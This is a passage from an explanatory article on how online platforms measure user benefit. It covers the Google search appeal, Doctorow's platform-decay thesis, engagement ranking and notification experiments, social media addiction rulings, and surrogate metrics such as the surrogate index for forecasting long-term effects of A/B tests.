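Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose the search engine that served their users best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in October, the government defends the ruling but argues that Mehta should have determined whether competition could recover without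 a ban on the payments. The government warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to suppress the threat from AI products while the market is still open.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but Google did not have to hand over data straight away. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), a technical committee had still not settled the licence terms or privacy rules in May. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, so the appeals court had not ruled by the start of that month.

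AI assistants could make the 2020 study out of date. People disappointed by Google's results now have an alternative that barely existed then, so the same fall in quality might cost Google more. Alphabet's figures show no sign of a mass departure. Its chief executive said in 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but Gomes and Thakur had explained in 2019 why rising queries are poor evidence that people are satisfied.

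### Testing Doctorow's account of platform decay

The best-known explanation of why online services get worse is the writer Cory Doctorow's account of a process he calls "enshittification". In an essay from January 2023 and a later book, he argues that a platform first treats its users well to attract them. Once they find it hard to leave, it makes the service worse for them in order to benefit business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. When those customers also depend on the platform, it takes the value for itself, and eventually it dies. Doctorow argues that competition, regulation, the freedom to modify or connect to a service, and the power of the company's own workers used to restrain this process.

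The evidence on captive users fits his account reasonably well. Google's revenue hardly fell when its results got worse, and the FTC describes Amazon's ads similarly. Mehta found that Google could charge more for text ads than a competitive market would allow, which matches the stage at which business customers suffer. The emails also show workers restraining the company, with Gomes and Sabharwal resisting changes that would have harmed users.

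But having the opportunity to make a service worse doesn't prove that a company did so. The 2020 study measured what lower quality would cost Google, but it doesn't show that Google lowered quality for everyone. The most damaging idea in the emails, turning off spelling correction, comes from someone who was ridiculing it. More ads don't always make a service worse either, since people in Sahni and Zhang's experiment searched more when ads were more prominent.

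The sequence is also less one-way than Doctorow suggests. Google halved its mobile ads when it was already dominant, because it had measured how users responded and expected the cut to earn it more. In 2017, Google found that Bing delivered its first result sooner 98% of the time, and started a successful project to speed up its own pages. In 2023, it launched its chatbot Bard a day before Microsoft announced one for Bing. These cases support his claim that competition restrains decay, but they show that a dominant service can improve.

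Some apparent enshittification may instead be error. A company that relies on two-week tests can unintentionally harm both its users and its own long-run profit. It can correct this by measuring better, as Google did with mobile ads. If users are captive, however, harming them is profitable even in the long run, so better measurement gives the company no reason to stop, and the remedy has to come from competition or regulation. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart until the company runs a long experiment and either reverses the change or keeps it.

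Doctorow's last stage, in which the platform dies, has the least support. Google's search revenue was still growing at 12% a year in late 2026, more than seven years after the code yellow. This growth doesn't refute him, because he gives no date by which a decaying platform must fail, but it does mean that Google can't serve as an example of a platform that died. His claim about captivity is easier to test. If he is right, Google's search results should improve, or its ad load should fall, once rivals have its data and people can switch more easily.

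## Clickbait, notifications and whether retention shows that users benefit

People may stay with a service because leaving is hard, as Doctorow argues, but they may also stay out of habit or impulse. This matters especially for social media feeds and video services, which choose what to show without waiting for a query. Most do so by predicting what each person will click, watch or comment on, which favours whatever attracts attention, even if people regret it afterwards. In long tests at Facebook and YouTube, holding back some of this material eventually increased use. It is harder to tell whether more use means that people are better off.

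### How a feed ranks its items

For each user and each item, a machine-learning model estimates the chance of various responses. The service multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = a × chance of a click + b × chance of a comment + c × expected watch time + …

The feed shows the highest-scoring items first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of 18 workshop participants, mostly from large platforms. It reports that the full scoring formula often has hundreds more terms.

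People decide whether to click after seeing only a title and a picture. A model trained on clicks therefore learns which titles and pictures attract clicks, but not whether the content matches them. Disappointing content can even lead to more clicks. YouTube's post *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, who opens one video after another and finds only other fans talking about the match. Each failed attempt adds a click, just as failed searches added to Bing's queries when a bug made its results worse.

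YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, retention rose in the long term. However, watch time has a similar weakness, because people sometimes watch for hours and wish they hadn't. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings of everyone who did not answer.

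The choice of measure can decide which video wins. In this invented example, YouTube shows each of three videos to 100 people:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Share giving 4–5 stars | Total minutes | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 20 | 1 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Hard-to-stop compilation | 15 | 10 | 30% | 150 | 45 |
| Useful tutorial | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80 | 64 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading title first, ranking by watch time favours the compilation, and ranking by valued minutes favours the tutorial.

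Engagement ranking makes people use a service more than a chronological feed does. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which a partly chronological feed cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running group with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The normal feeds also used measures of quality, so the experiments do not show how ranking by predicted engagement alone would affect use.

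### Fewer notifications and more use

For a year, Facebook sent one group of users only the few notifications it expected them to value most. Its data scientists described the test in *Notifications: why less is more*, a post quoted in a personal blog entry, *Analytics at Meta* (2023). People who got fewer notifications used Facebook less at first. The loss gradually shrank, and after a year they were using it more than people who received the normal number.

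For example, suppose someone opens Facebook ten times a week, six times unprompted and four times because of a notification. If Facebook sends fewer notifications and the prompted visits fall to one, the total drops to seven at once. If the person gradually comes to open the app ten times a week unprompted, the total rises to 11. The data scientists give a similar explanation, saying that less disruption led to more "organic usage". The blog's author suggests another, that people start ignoring notifications when they get too many, as they do with ads. Facebook could distinguish the two by checking whether the extra visits began with a notification.

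The quoted account gives no effect sizes. The data scientists also wrote it to persuade other companies, and they might not have publicised a year-long test in which use never recovered.

Some notifications don't even help in the short term. A model that predicts clicks will choose people who are likely to respond, including many who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of visiting with a notification and an 88% chance without, while another has a 30% chance with and a 10% chance without. The first is more likely to click, but the notification adds only two percentage points to their chance of visiting, compared with 20 for the second. Meta (2022) describes a model for Instagram that chooses whom to notify based on this increase. Using it, the company sent substantially fewer notifications than with its click model and saw no decline in engagement. Facebook's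 year-long test is stronger evidence about delayed effects, because it also removed notifications that did bring people back.

Facebook predicts how likely a person is to want a notification and, separately, how likely they are to open the app after receiving it, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*.

### Clickbait filters that looked like failures

Facebook's ranking formula also contains quality terms, which raise or lower an item's score regardless of who sees it. The company removed some of these terms for a randomly chosen group of users, known internally as the "minimal integrity holdout". Cunningham and colleagues report that removing the terms for clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the biggest effects. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years it was less active than other users.

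A team testing these filters for a month would have seen the same result in reverse, a loss of about 0.4% in impressions, and might have dropped the filters. The later result is harder to interpret because Cunningham and colleagues take it from a 2023 book by Horwitz and do not give its size. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that long holdouts often compare the held-out users with users of a service that keeps changing. If Facebook added new quality terms during the two years and withheld those as well, the final difference reflects both the new terms and the ones it removed at the start.

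YouTube ran a similar test in the opposite direction by lowering the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout. In its own post, YouTube reported an increase of 0.5% over two and a half months. If that is an average from the same test, and watch time was 0.5% lower throughout the first three weeks, it must have averaged about 0.9% higher over the remaining eight.

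Sigerson and colleagues' participants said such reversals are more common in certain cases, including changes to content quality. One possible reason is that low-quality items attract more engagement at the moment people see them. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike it. In a 2020 analysis, Facebook found that users were less likely to call posts "good for the world" if they were in the top 1% or 2% by reach.

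YouTube disagrees, at least about its own service. It has seen no evidence that borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average, and it points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos. Both companies could be right, because a ranking algorithm picks the most engaging items, and a category with low average engagement can still supply many of them.

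The relationship between engagement and quality is also hard to measure from what people see in their feeds. Suppose a service scores each item for both and shows only items whose scores total at least 10. An item with an engagement score of 3 appears only if its quality score is 7 or more, but one with an engagement score of 9 needs a quality score of just 1. Among the items shown, those with higher engagement scores will tend to have lower quality scores, even if the two are unrelated across all items. Cunningham and colleagues recognise this problem, but their participants still thought there was enough evidence of a real conflict in many places.

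### A user who would rather stop

In these cases, a company that wanted more use in the long run had reason to offer better content. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that measuring use over a long period can still mislead a company that cares only about its users' happiness, because what people do doesn't always show what they want. The paper compares the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

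In their model, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views a series of items. While the reflective self is interested, each item brings it an average value of v. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Viewing an item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stop.

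A session therefore has a part that the reflective self wants and a part that it doesn't. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and the second p/(1 − p), which gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing what the impulsive self will do. If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away.

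Suppose that q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1. The person then wants to see ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the service makes its content harder to stop watching without making it any better:

| p | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, sessions get 40% longer and the user's benefit falls by 80%. The user keeps coming back throughout, so the harm doesn't show up in retention. At a slightly higher p, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a service can change only p, the value of p that makes sessions longest leaves the user with no benefit.

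Better content can produce the same session length. If the service keeps p at zero and raises q until people want 14 items, sessions also last 14 items, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. A company that records only session length cannot distinguish the two cases. YouTube told video makers that it was optimising for how much a video contributes to a longer viewing session, which is close to the session length measured in this model.

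Content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this by letting v rise with p. If v is 1.5 + 0.4p in the example, the user does best when p is 0.5, with 11 items and a benefit of 6. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, with nearly 19 items, but the user gets no benefit from them. As engagement increases, the user's benefit rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls.

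When users differ, retention is more informative, but mainly about those who are close to leaving. Suppose that 90 users are like the one in the table and ten others get only 1.2 in value from each item. When p rises from 0 to 0.75, those ten leave and the other 90 watch more. Retention falls by 10% and total viewing rises by 17%, but total benefit falls by 62%, mostly because the users who stay benefit less.

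Retention on real services may hide more harm than the model suggests. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit and correctly predicts how long the session will last. But a notification can lead someone to open an app on impulse, and people may underestimate how long they will stay. Either can keep users coming back even when the visits leave them worse off. On the other hand, the model counts only the reflective self's preferences. Someone who enjoys an unplanned hour of videos has not necessarily made a mistake, and treating the plan as the person's true preference is a value judgement.

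Experiments in which people stop using social media offer a more direct test. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies by Tromholt and by Allcott and colleagues in which people induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Paul (2025) reports a similar finding from an internal Meta study that began in 2019, in the news summary *Meta quietly shut Project Mercury, which found users felt better*. People who quit Facebook felt less lonely and anxious after just a week, and Meta later ended the study.

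People in such studies know that they have quit and may expect to feel better, which could influence their answers. The results also seem to conflict with the survey in which a typical user wanted about $31 to give up Facebook for a month. Users chose that amount deliberately, so impulse alone does not easily explain it. People may value Facebook for things that questions about mood don't measure, such as hearing about events or keeping in touch. They may also overestimate how much they would miss it.

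### What people say and what they choose

Researchers can also ask people directly what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more emotional and hostile tweets about political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose; Cunningham and colleagues cite a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, which is small by the usual standards of survey research.

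Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. Users would see less angry, partisan and hostile content, but possibly more that agreed with their views.

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that users' choices are better evidence than surveys. Ticking a box takes almost no time compared with watching a video, and people may give the answer that makes them look good. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence for this view. Survey answers change with the wording, and most people give a post four or five points out of five when asked whether it was worth their time. At one platform, predicted answers typically correlated with real ones at about 0.2, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Companies can also try different questions until one supports a decision they already want to make.

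But choices depend on how a company presents them. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, compares two defaults for an option to hide like counts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, whereas 35% kept it when it was already on. Most users seem to want to see the counts, since 65% turned the option off. For about a third, however, the default decided whether they saw the counts, so their behaviour is little evidence of what they prefer.

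Behaviour that is more deliberate than scrolling may be better evidence than either a click or a survey. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that actions such as bookmarking an item, following its author or writing a long comment tended to matter more for retention. Facebook tested a model that predicted dislike from actions such as clicking the X on a post. Adding it to the ranking increased the share of posts that surveyed users considered worth their time by 3.3% and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

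A company might prefer to measure well-being itself, but ordinary tests are rarely large enough to detect changes in it. Even major changes to ranking typically move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,400 survey answers in each group by the formula given earlier, and detecting 0.01 requires 160,000. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being compared with a six-month holdout. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.02 standard deviations or more.

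Narrower questions are more useful, because a company can act on the answers even if it can't show that users are happier. Cunningham and colleagues' participants had found that they could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that it was difficult to improve teenagers' general well-being. An Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% but didn't affect overall well-being.

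### Heavy users and the addiction cases

In 2026 American courts began to treat heavy use as possible evidence of harm. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) concludes a case the state's attorney general brought against Meta. According to PPC Land, a jury found in March that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total.

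In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also contributed substantially to a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address harm to children's mental health from the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram (MLex, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies*, 2026).

The trial made some of Meta's usage data public. Tech Policy Press reports that the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on the two services between 2020 and 2024. These teenagers would look like the most satisfied users by any measure of engagement or retention. If a change harmed them but slightly pleased everyone else, a test of mean satisfaction would probably still count it as an improvement.

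Heavy use alone doesn't prove that these teenagers wanted to use the services less. Some may have been talking to friends, and others may have tried to stop and failed. To tell the two groups apart, Meta would need to know how many had set themselves time limits and then ignored them, or how many said they regretted the time they spent.

The legal findings also leave the scientific question open. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. A judge upheld the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of addiction on which the verdicts rest. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument does not depend on that idea. They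 distinguish content that is hard to stop watching from an addictive substance, which also changes how much a person will want it later.

Biedscheid also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in New Mexico. PBS reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing it and plans to appeal. Ninety hours a month is about 21 hours a week, so if the limit covers both services together, the most active 1% would spend at least 30% less time on them. The limit would not affect a teenager who spends 15 hours a week on them and would rather spend five.

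## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

Even if a company only wants to know how often people will visit in six months, and not whether they benefit, it still has to forecast those visits from a test of a week or two. Medical researchers faced this problem first. A drug may take years to change how many patients die, so trials often measure something that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Researchers call such a measure a surrogate, and it serves the same purpose as a proxy metric in an A/B test.

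Surrogates can be badly wrong. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, describe three drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. People with these irregularities were almost four times as likely to die of heart problems, so researchers expected the drugs to save lives. US regulators approved them for serious cases before anyone had tested whether they did, and more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them. A trial then gave heart attack survivors either a placebo or one of two of these drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%); *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the group sizes.

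### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate:

chance of the outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment = chance of the outcome, given the surrogate alone

In other words, once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome.

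For a search engine, the outcome might be a user's visits in month six, and the surrogate might be their rate of successful searches in the first two weeks. The criterion holds if similar users with the same success rate visit equally often in month six, on average, whether they had the old ranking algorithm or the new one. It fails if the new algorithm also affects later visits in a way that the success rate doesn't reflect.

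Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by how many women developed advanced cancer, without waiting to count deaths. For that to work, screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without an advanced cancer, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Screening must also make no difference to the death rate among women with one, so the definition has to leave out the milder cases that screening catches early. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

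Whether a measure meets the criterion also depends on which treatments are compared. Prentice points out that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. For the same reason, a measure that works for changes to a search engine's ranking may fail for changes to its ads.

### Why correlation is not enough

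Fleming and DeMets warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses a simple graph to show that even a perfect correlation can mislead.

A version of this graph for a social media feed would show each user as a dot, with clicks per week during the test on the horizontal axis and visits in month six on the vertical axis. Suppose the control group's dots all lie on a straight line with two visits per click, and the treatment group's lie on a flatter line with one visit per click. Within either group, clicks predict visits perfectly. But if the control group averages five clicks and the treatment group seven, they average ten and seven visits respectively, so the change has increased average clicks by two and reduced average visits by three.

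Prentice's criterion requires the line relating clicks to visits to be the same for users who received a change and users who did not. If that line slopes upward, a change that increased clicks would also increase visits.

The lines can differ because the treatment changes what the measurement means. The 2003 paper cites a trial of finasteride, a drug for preventing prostate cancer. Fewer men on the drug developed the disease, but a larger share of their tumours were of a dangerous type, so a diagnosis was a more serious sign in that group than in the placebo group. A service that switches to misleading titles can change the meaning of a click in the same way.

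A treatment can also affect the outcome in ways that the short-term measure doesn't capture, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important reason why surrogates fail. They cite a review of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. On average, the treatments reduced cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. In a later trial, another drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lோwer cholesterol was therefore followed by fewer total deaths with simvastatin, but not with the earlier treatments as a group.

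### More clicks and fewer visits

In an invented example, a company finds from past data that each extra weekly click goes with 0.5 more visits in month six. It tests a change that makes titles more sensational, and users click two more times a week. The forecast is:

2 × 0.5 = +1.0 visits

But the new titles also make users trust the service less, which directly costs 1.5 visits. The true effect is:

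2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5 visits

The company would launch the change and lose visits. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this a surrogate paradox, where the treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. The calculation already assumes that each click causes 0.5 visits, so better evidence on the value of a click would not have corrected the forecast, and only evidence of the lost trust would have.

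Chen and colleagues show that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that meet several established criteria. It can happen when an average hides who gains and who loses. Suppose later visits depend only on clicks. Users with no clicks make one visit in month six, those with one click make five, and every further click adds 0.1 visits. Half the users are light users with one click each, and the other half are heavy users with 20. A change reduces the light users to no clicks and raises the heavy users to 25. Average clicks rise by two, but average visits fall by 1.75, because each light user makes four fewer visits while each heavy user makes only half a visit more.

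Prentice's criterion holds in this example, since two users with the same number of clicks make the same number of visits whichever version they have. The criterion guarantees that any change that affects visits also affects clicks in some way, but the average number of clicks may not move in the same direction as visits. A company can avoid this particular mistake by forecasting each user's visits and then averaging the forecasts.

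### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn this idea into a general method, which can combine many short-term measures in one forecast. It uses two sets of data, neither of which is enough by itself:

| | Which version the user had | Short-term behaviour and user traits | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past users | Not recorded | Known | Known |
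| Users in the A/B test | Known | Known | Not yet known |

The company first uses the past data to calculate the average outcome for each combination of short-term behaviour (s) and traits that existed before the test (x), such as age or how long someone has had an account. This is the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = average long-term outcome of past users with behaviour s and traits x

It then gives each user in the test the index value that matches their behaviour and traits, and compares the two groups:

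estimated effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

Here is an invented example with one short-term measure, the number of days a user was active in the first week:

| Active days in week one | Past users' visits in month six | Share of control group | Share of treatment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 2–4 | 8 | 30% | 32% |
| 5–7 | 20 | 20% | 23% |

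The control group's average index is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.20 × 20 = 7.4 visits. The same calculation gives 8.06 for the treatment group, so the company forecasts a gain of 0.66 visits per user, or about 9%.

With many measures, there are too many combinations for a table, so analysts fit a statistical model instead. The simplest kind multiplies the effect on each measure by a weight learned from past users, then adds up the results. These weights replace a manager's judgement of how much a click matters compared with a comment. The model can also correct the forecast for sensational titles if the company adds a measure of disappointment. Suppose users often click and come straight back, and in past data each quick return goes with 0.75 fewer visits. If the new titles add two quick returns a week, the forecast becomes 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, which is correct.

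The method works because of a chain of substitutions. Write E(Y | …) for the average outcome among people who match the description after the bar. The treatment group's real average in month six is the average, over its members, of:

E(Y | s, x, treatment group)

= E(Y | s, x, anyone in the test), if short-term behaviour captures the whole effect

= E(Y | s, x, past users), if the relation is the same in both sets of data

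The last line is the index, which the company can calculate. The same steps apply to the control group.

### What can break the assumptions

Athey and colleagues call the three assumptions unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability.

Unconfoundedness means that nothing except known traits affects both which version people get and how they behave. An A/B test meets this assumption if the random assignment works. But the company can't use random assignment to learn why past users who were active in week one also visited often in month six. Some of them had more free time in both periods. If free time explains two-thirds of the differences in the table above, a change that makes people more active in week one adds 0.22 visits, not 0.66.

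This kind of confounding breaks the surrogacy assumption, which is Prentice's criterion with user traits added. Some people in the treatment group who were active on five days would have been active on only four days without the change. They have less free time than people in the control group who were active on five days, so they will visit less later. Knowing which version someone had therefore improves the forecast of their later visits, even when their short-term behaviour is known.

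Participants in the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues expected such bias on online platforms, and those from media companies doubted that anyone could ever remove it. In Pandora's listening records, more ads appeared to reduce subscriptions, when in fact they increased them. Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to cases with unobserved confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) builds the index from many past experiments, in which random assignment raises or lowers people's short-term activity without changing how much free time they have.

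Surrogacy also fails if the change affects the outcome by a route that nobody measured, such as a loss of trust. This error can be worse than a wrong weight. If past data overstate the value of a click by 20%, the forecast from clicks is 20% too high but has the right sign. The error from leaving out lost trust has no such limit. If a change drove people away without changing clicks, the index would forecast no effect.

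Comparability means that the same short-term behaviour leads to the same average outcome for past users as for people in the test. It can fail because of the season. Someone who visits a shopping site every day in December may be buying presents and not return until the next year. It can also fail when a company tries something new. Athey and colleagues describe an index based on past ads that told people about a product, and people who clicked on those ads often bought it. The company then tests a clickbait ad, which attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error.

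A forecast that is correct for the users in a short test may not hold for all users. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests over-represent highly active users. Someone who visits at random about once every 30 days has a 37% chance of appearing in a two-week test, while almost every daily user will appear. If occasional visitors are more easily put off than active ones, the test will understate the harm to the whole user base.

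The company can't test these assumptions with its two original datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the data could contradict the assumptions, because neither dataset records both which version people had and their long-term outcomes. Only an experiment that has run long enough to show those outcomes can test the assumptions.

### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tried the method on such an experiment. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients in Riverside, California, to a job assistance programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the average share of quarters in which people had a job was 6.4 percentage points higher in the programme group than in the control group.

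Athey and colleagues hid the later results for Riverside and tried to predict them. As past data, they used 13,725 people from similar trials in three other places in California, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. The short-term measures were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The table compares the forecasts with the simple approach of assuming that the average effect so far will continue:

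| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Forecast from the index (points) | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true effect of 6.4 points. The average effect over those quarters was almost twice the true value, because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find and its early advantage later shrank. This average needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the true value. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and an estimate is normally within about two standard errors of the true value. The index also worked for earnings, forecasting a gain of $239 a quarter from six quarters of data when the true gain was $249.

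The task was easier because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so the index had to predict only the remaining 30. An effect of 11.7 points in six of the 36 quarters contributes 1.95 points to the final result, or 30% of it.

Choosing six quarters is also easier in hindsight. After three quarters, the index gave an estimate of 4.2 points with a standard error of 0.4, and the Riverside data available then would not have shown that this was too low. With the full data, Athey and colleagues could check whether being in the programme still predicted employment after accounting for the short-term measures. Being in the programme added 5.2 points to predicted employment when they used one quarter of measures, almost exactly what the index had missed, but only 0.4 when they used six, which could easily be chance.

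Oddly, comparability failed its test with six quarters of data, when the forecast was good, and passed with one quarter, when it was poor. People in Riverside went on to work about one percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early record. This need not harm the forecast. If the index is one point too high for everyone, the error is the same in the programme and control groups and cancels out when they are compared. An error matters only if it is larger for some kinds of early record than for others, because the programme changes how many people have each kind.

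One success does not show that six quarters would be enough for other job programmes, let alone how many weeks would be enough for a search engine. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Companies have begun similar checks on their own products. Netflix, for example, has used its past A/B tests.

### Why an index can look too precise

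After one quarter, the programme's effect estimated from the index was 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3. The true effect was 6.4 points, far outside the range of about 0.5 to 1.7 that an analyst would normally infer from that estimate.

An index often has a small standard error because predictions vary less than real outcomes. One person may stop visiting in month five because their phone breaks, and another may visit every day because they have changed jobs. First-week behaviour predicts neither, so both events add noise to the real outcome but not to the index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) notes that, if surrogacy holds, the index is more efficient than the outcome itself because the variation it leaves out is irrelevant. In the job-training study, the index based on six quarters had a standard error of 0.6 points, half the 1.2 points for the real nine-year result,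 although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 35%.

If surrogacy fails, the index may leave out part of the effect, and its smaller standard error is then misleading. When the short-term measures explain a share R² of the variation in the outcome, the standard deviation of the predictions is R times that of the outcome, and the standard error shrinks in roughly the same proportion. Measures that explain only 4% of the variation would reduce it to about a fifth, which an ordinary test could match only with 25 times as many users. At the extreme, an index based on useless measures would give every user the same forecast, so the estimated effect would be exactly zero, with no margin of error.

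Sigerson and colleagues' participants had seen such narrow margins in practice. They warned that a precise forecast that later proves wrong can greatly damage trust in the method.

A company can widen the margin to allow for effects that bypass the index if it is confident of a limit on their size. Athey and colleagues show that if any such effect is at most c in either direction, the true effect lies within c of the index, apart from chance error. For the sensational titles, with a forecast of +1.0 visits and a possible direct effect of up to 1.5 in either direction, the range runs from −0.5 to +2.5, so the company could not say whether the change would help.

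The range is even wider if a company will not set any limit. Without assuming surrogacy, the first six quarters of job-training data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so the forecast's precision came almost entirely from that assumption.

### Changes that stay in place

Surrogacy is especially doubtful for a permanent change. Once a training course ends, it can affect people only through what they gained from it, whereas a new ranking algorithm or a heavier ad load keeps affecting users every day after the test. Prentice discusses a similar case, in which researchers use deaths in the first two years of a trial to stand in for all deaths. This is valid only if the treatment does not affect the death rate after those two years.

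An invented example shows how large the error can be. In any week, two-thirds of a service's users are active. Of those, 95% are active again the following week, while 10% of inactive users come back. The company then makes a permanent change that lowers the 95% to 94%. After one week, the share of active users has fallen from 66.7% to 66.0%.

A surrogate index based on this first week would forecast almost no effect after half a year. People often stop and resume using the service, so past users who were active in week one were only 1.7 percentage points more likely to be active in week 26 than those who were not. The index multiplies the first week's drop of 0.7 points by 0.017 and forecasts a loss of about 0.01 points. But the change drives away a few more people every week, and by week 26 the share of active users is 4.1 points lower. The forecast would have been correct if the change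 had lasted only one week.

A short-term measure can also overestimate a gain when people get used to a change. In Microsoft's test of a new mail button on msn.com, an index based on the first day would have forecast too large a gain by counting confused users' clicks as interest.

One alternative is to assume a Markov structure, which means that what happens next week depends only on a user's state this week and the version they have. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, describe a method of this kind by Tran and colleagues. It also assumes stationarity, meaning that the rules for moving between states do not change over time. In the example, the company would use the test to estimate that 94% of active users stay active and 10% of inactive users return. It could then work out where the share of active users will settle:

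return rate / (return rate + departure rate) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.06) = 62.5%

This correctly forecasts an eventual fall of 4.2 points from a test that showed a fall of only 0.7. But it also magnifies errors. If the 94% could be wrong by one point either way, the forecast ranges from no loss to a loss of 7.8 points.

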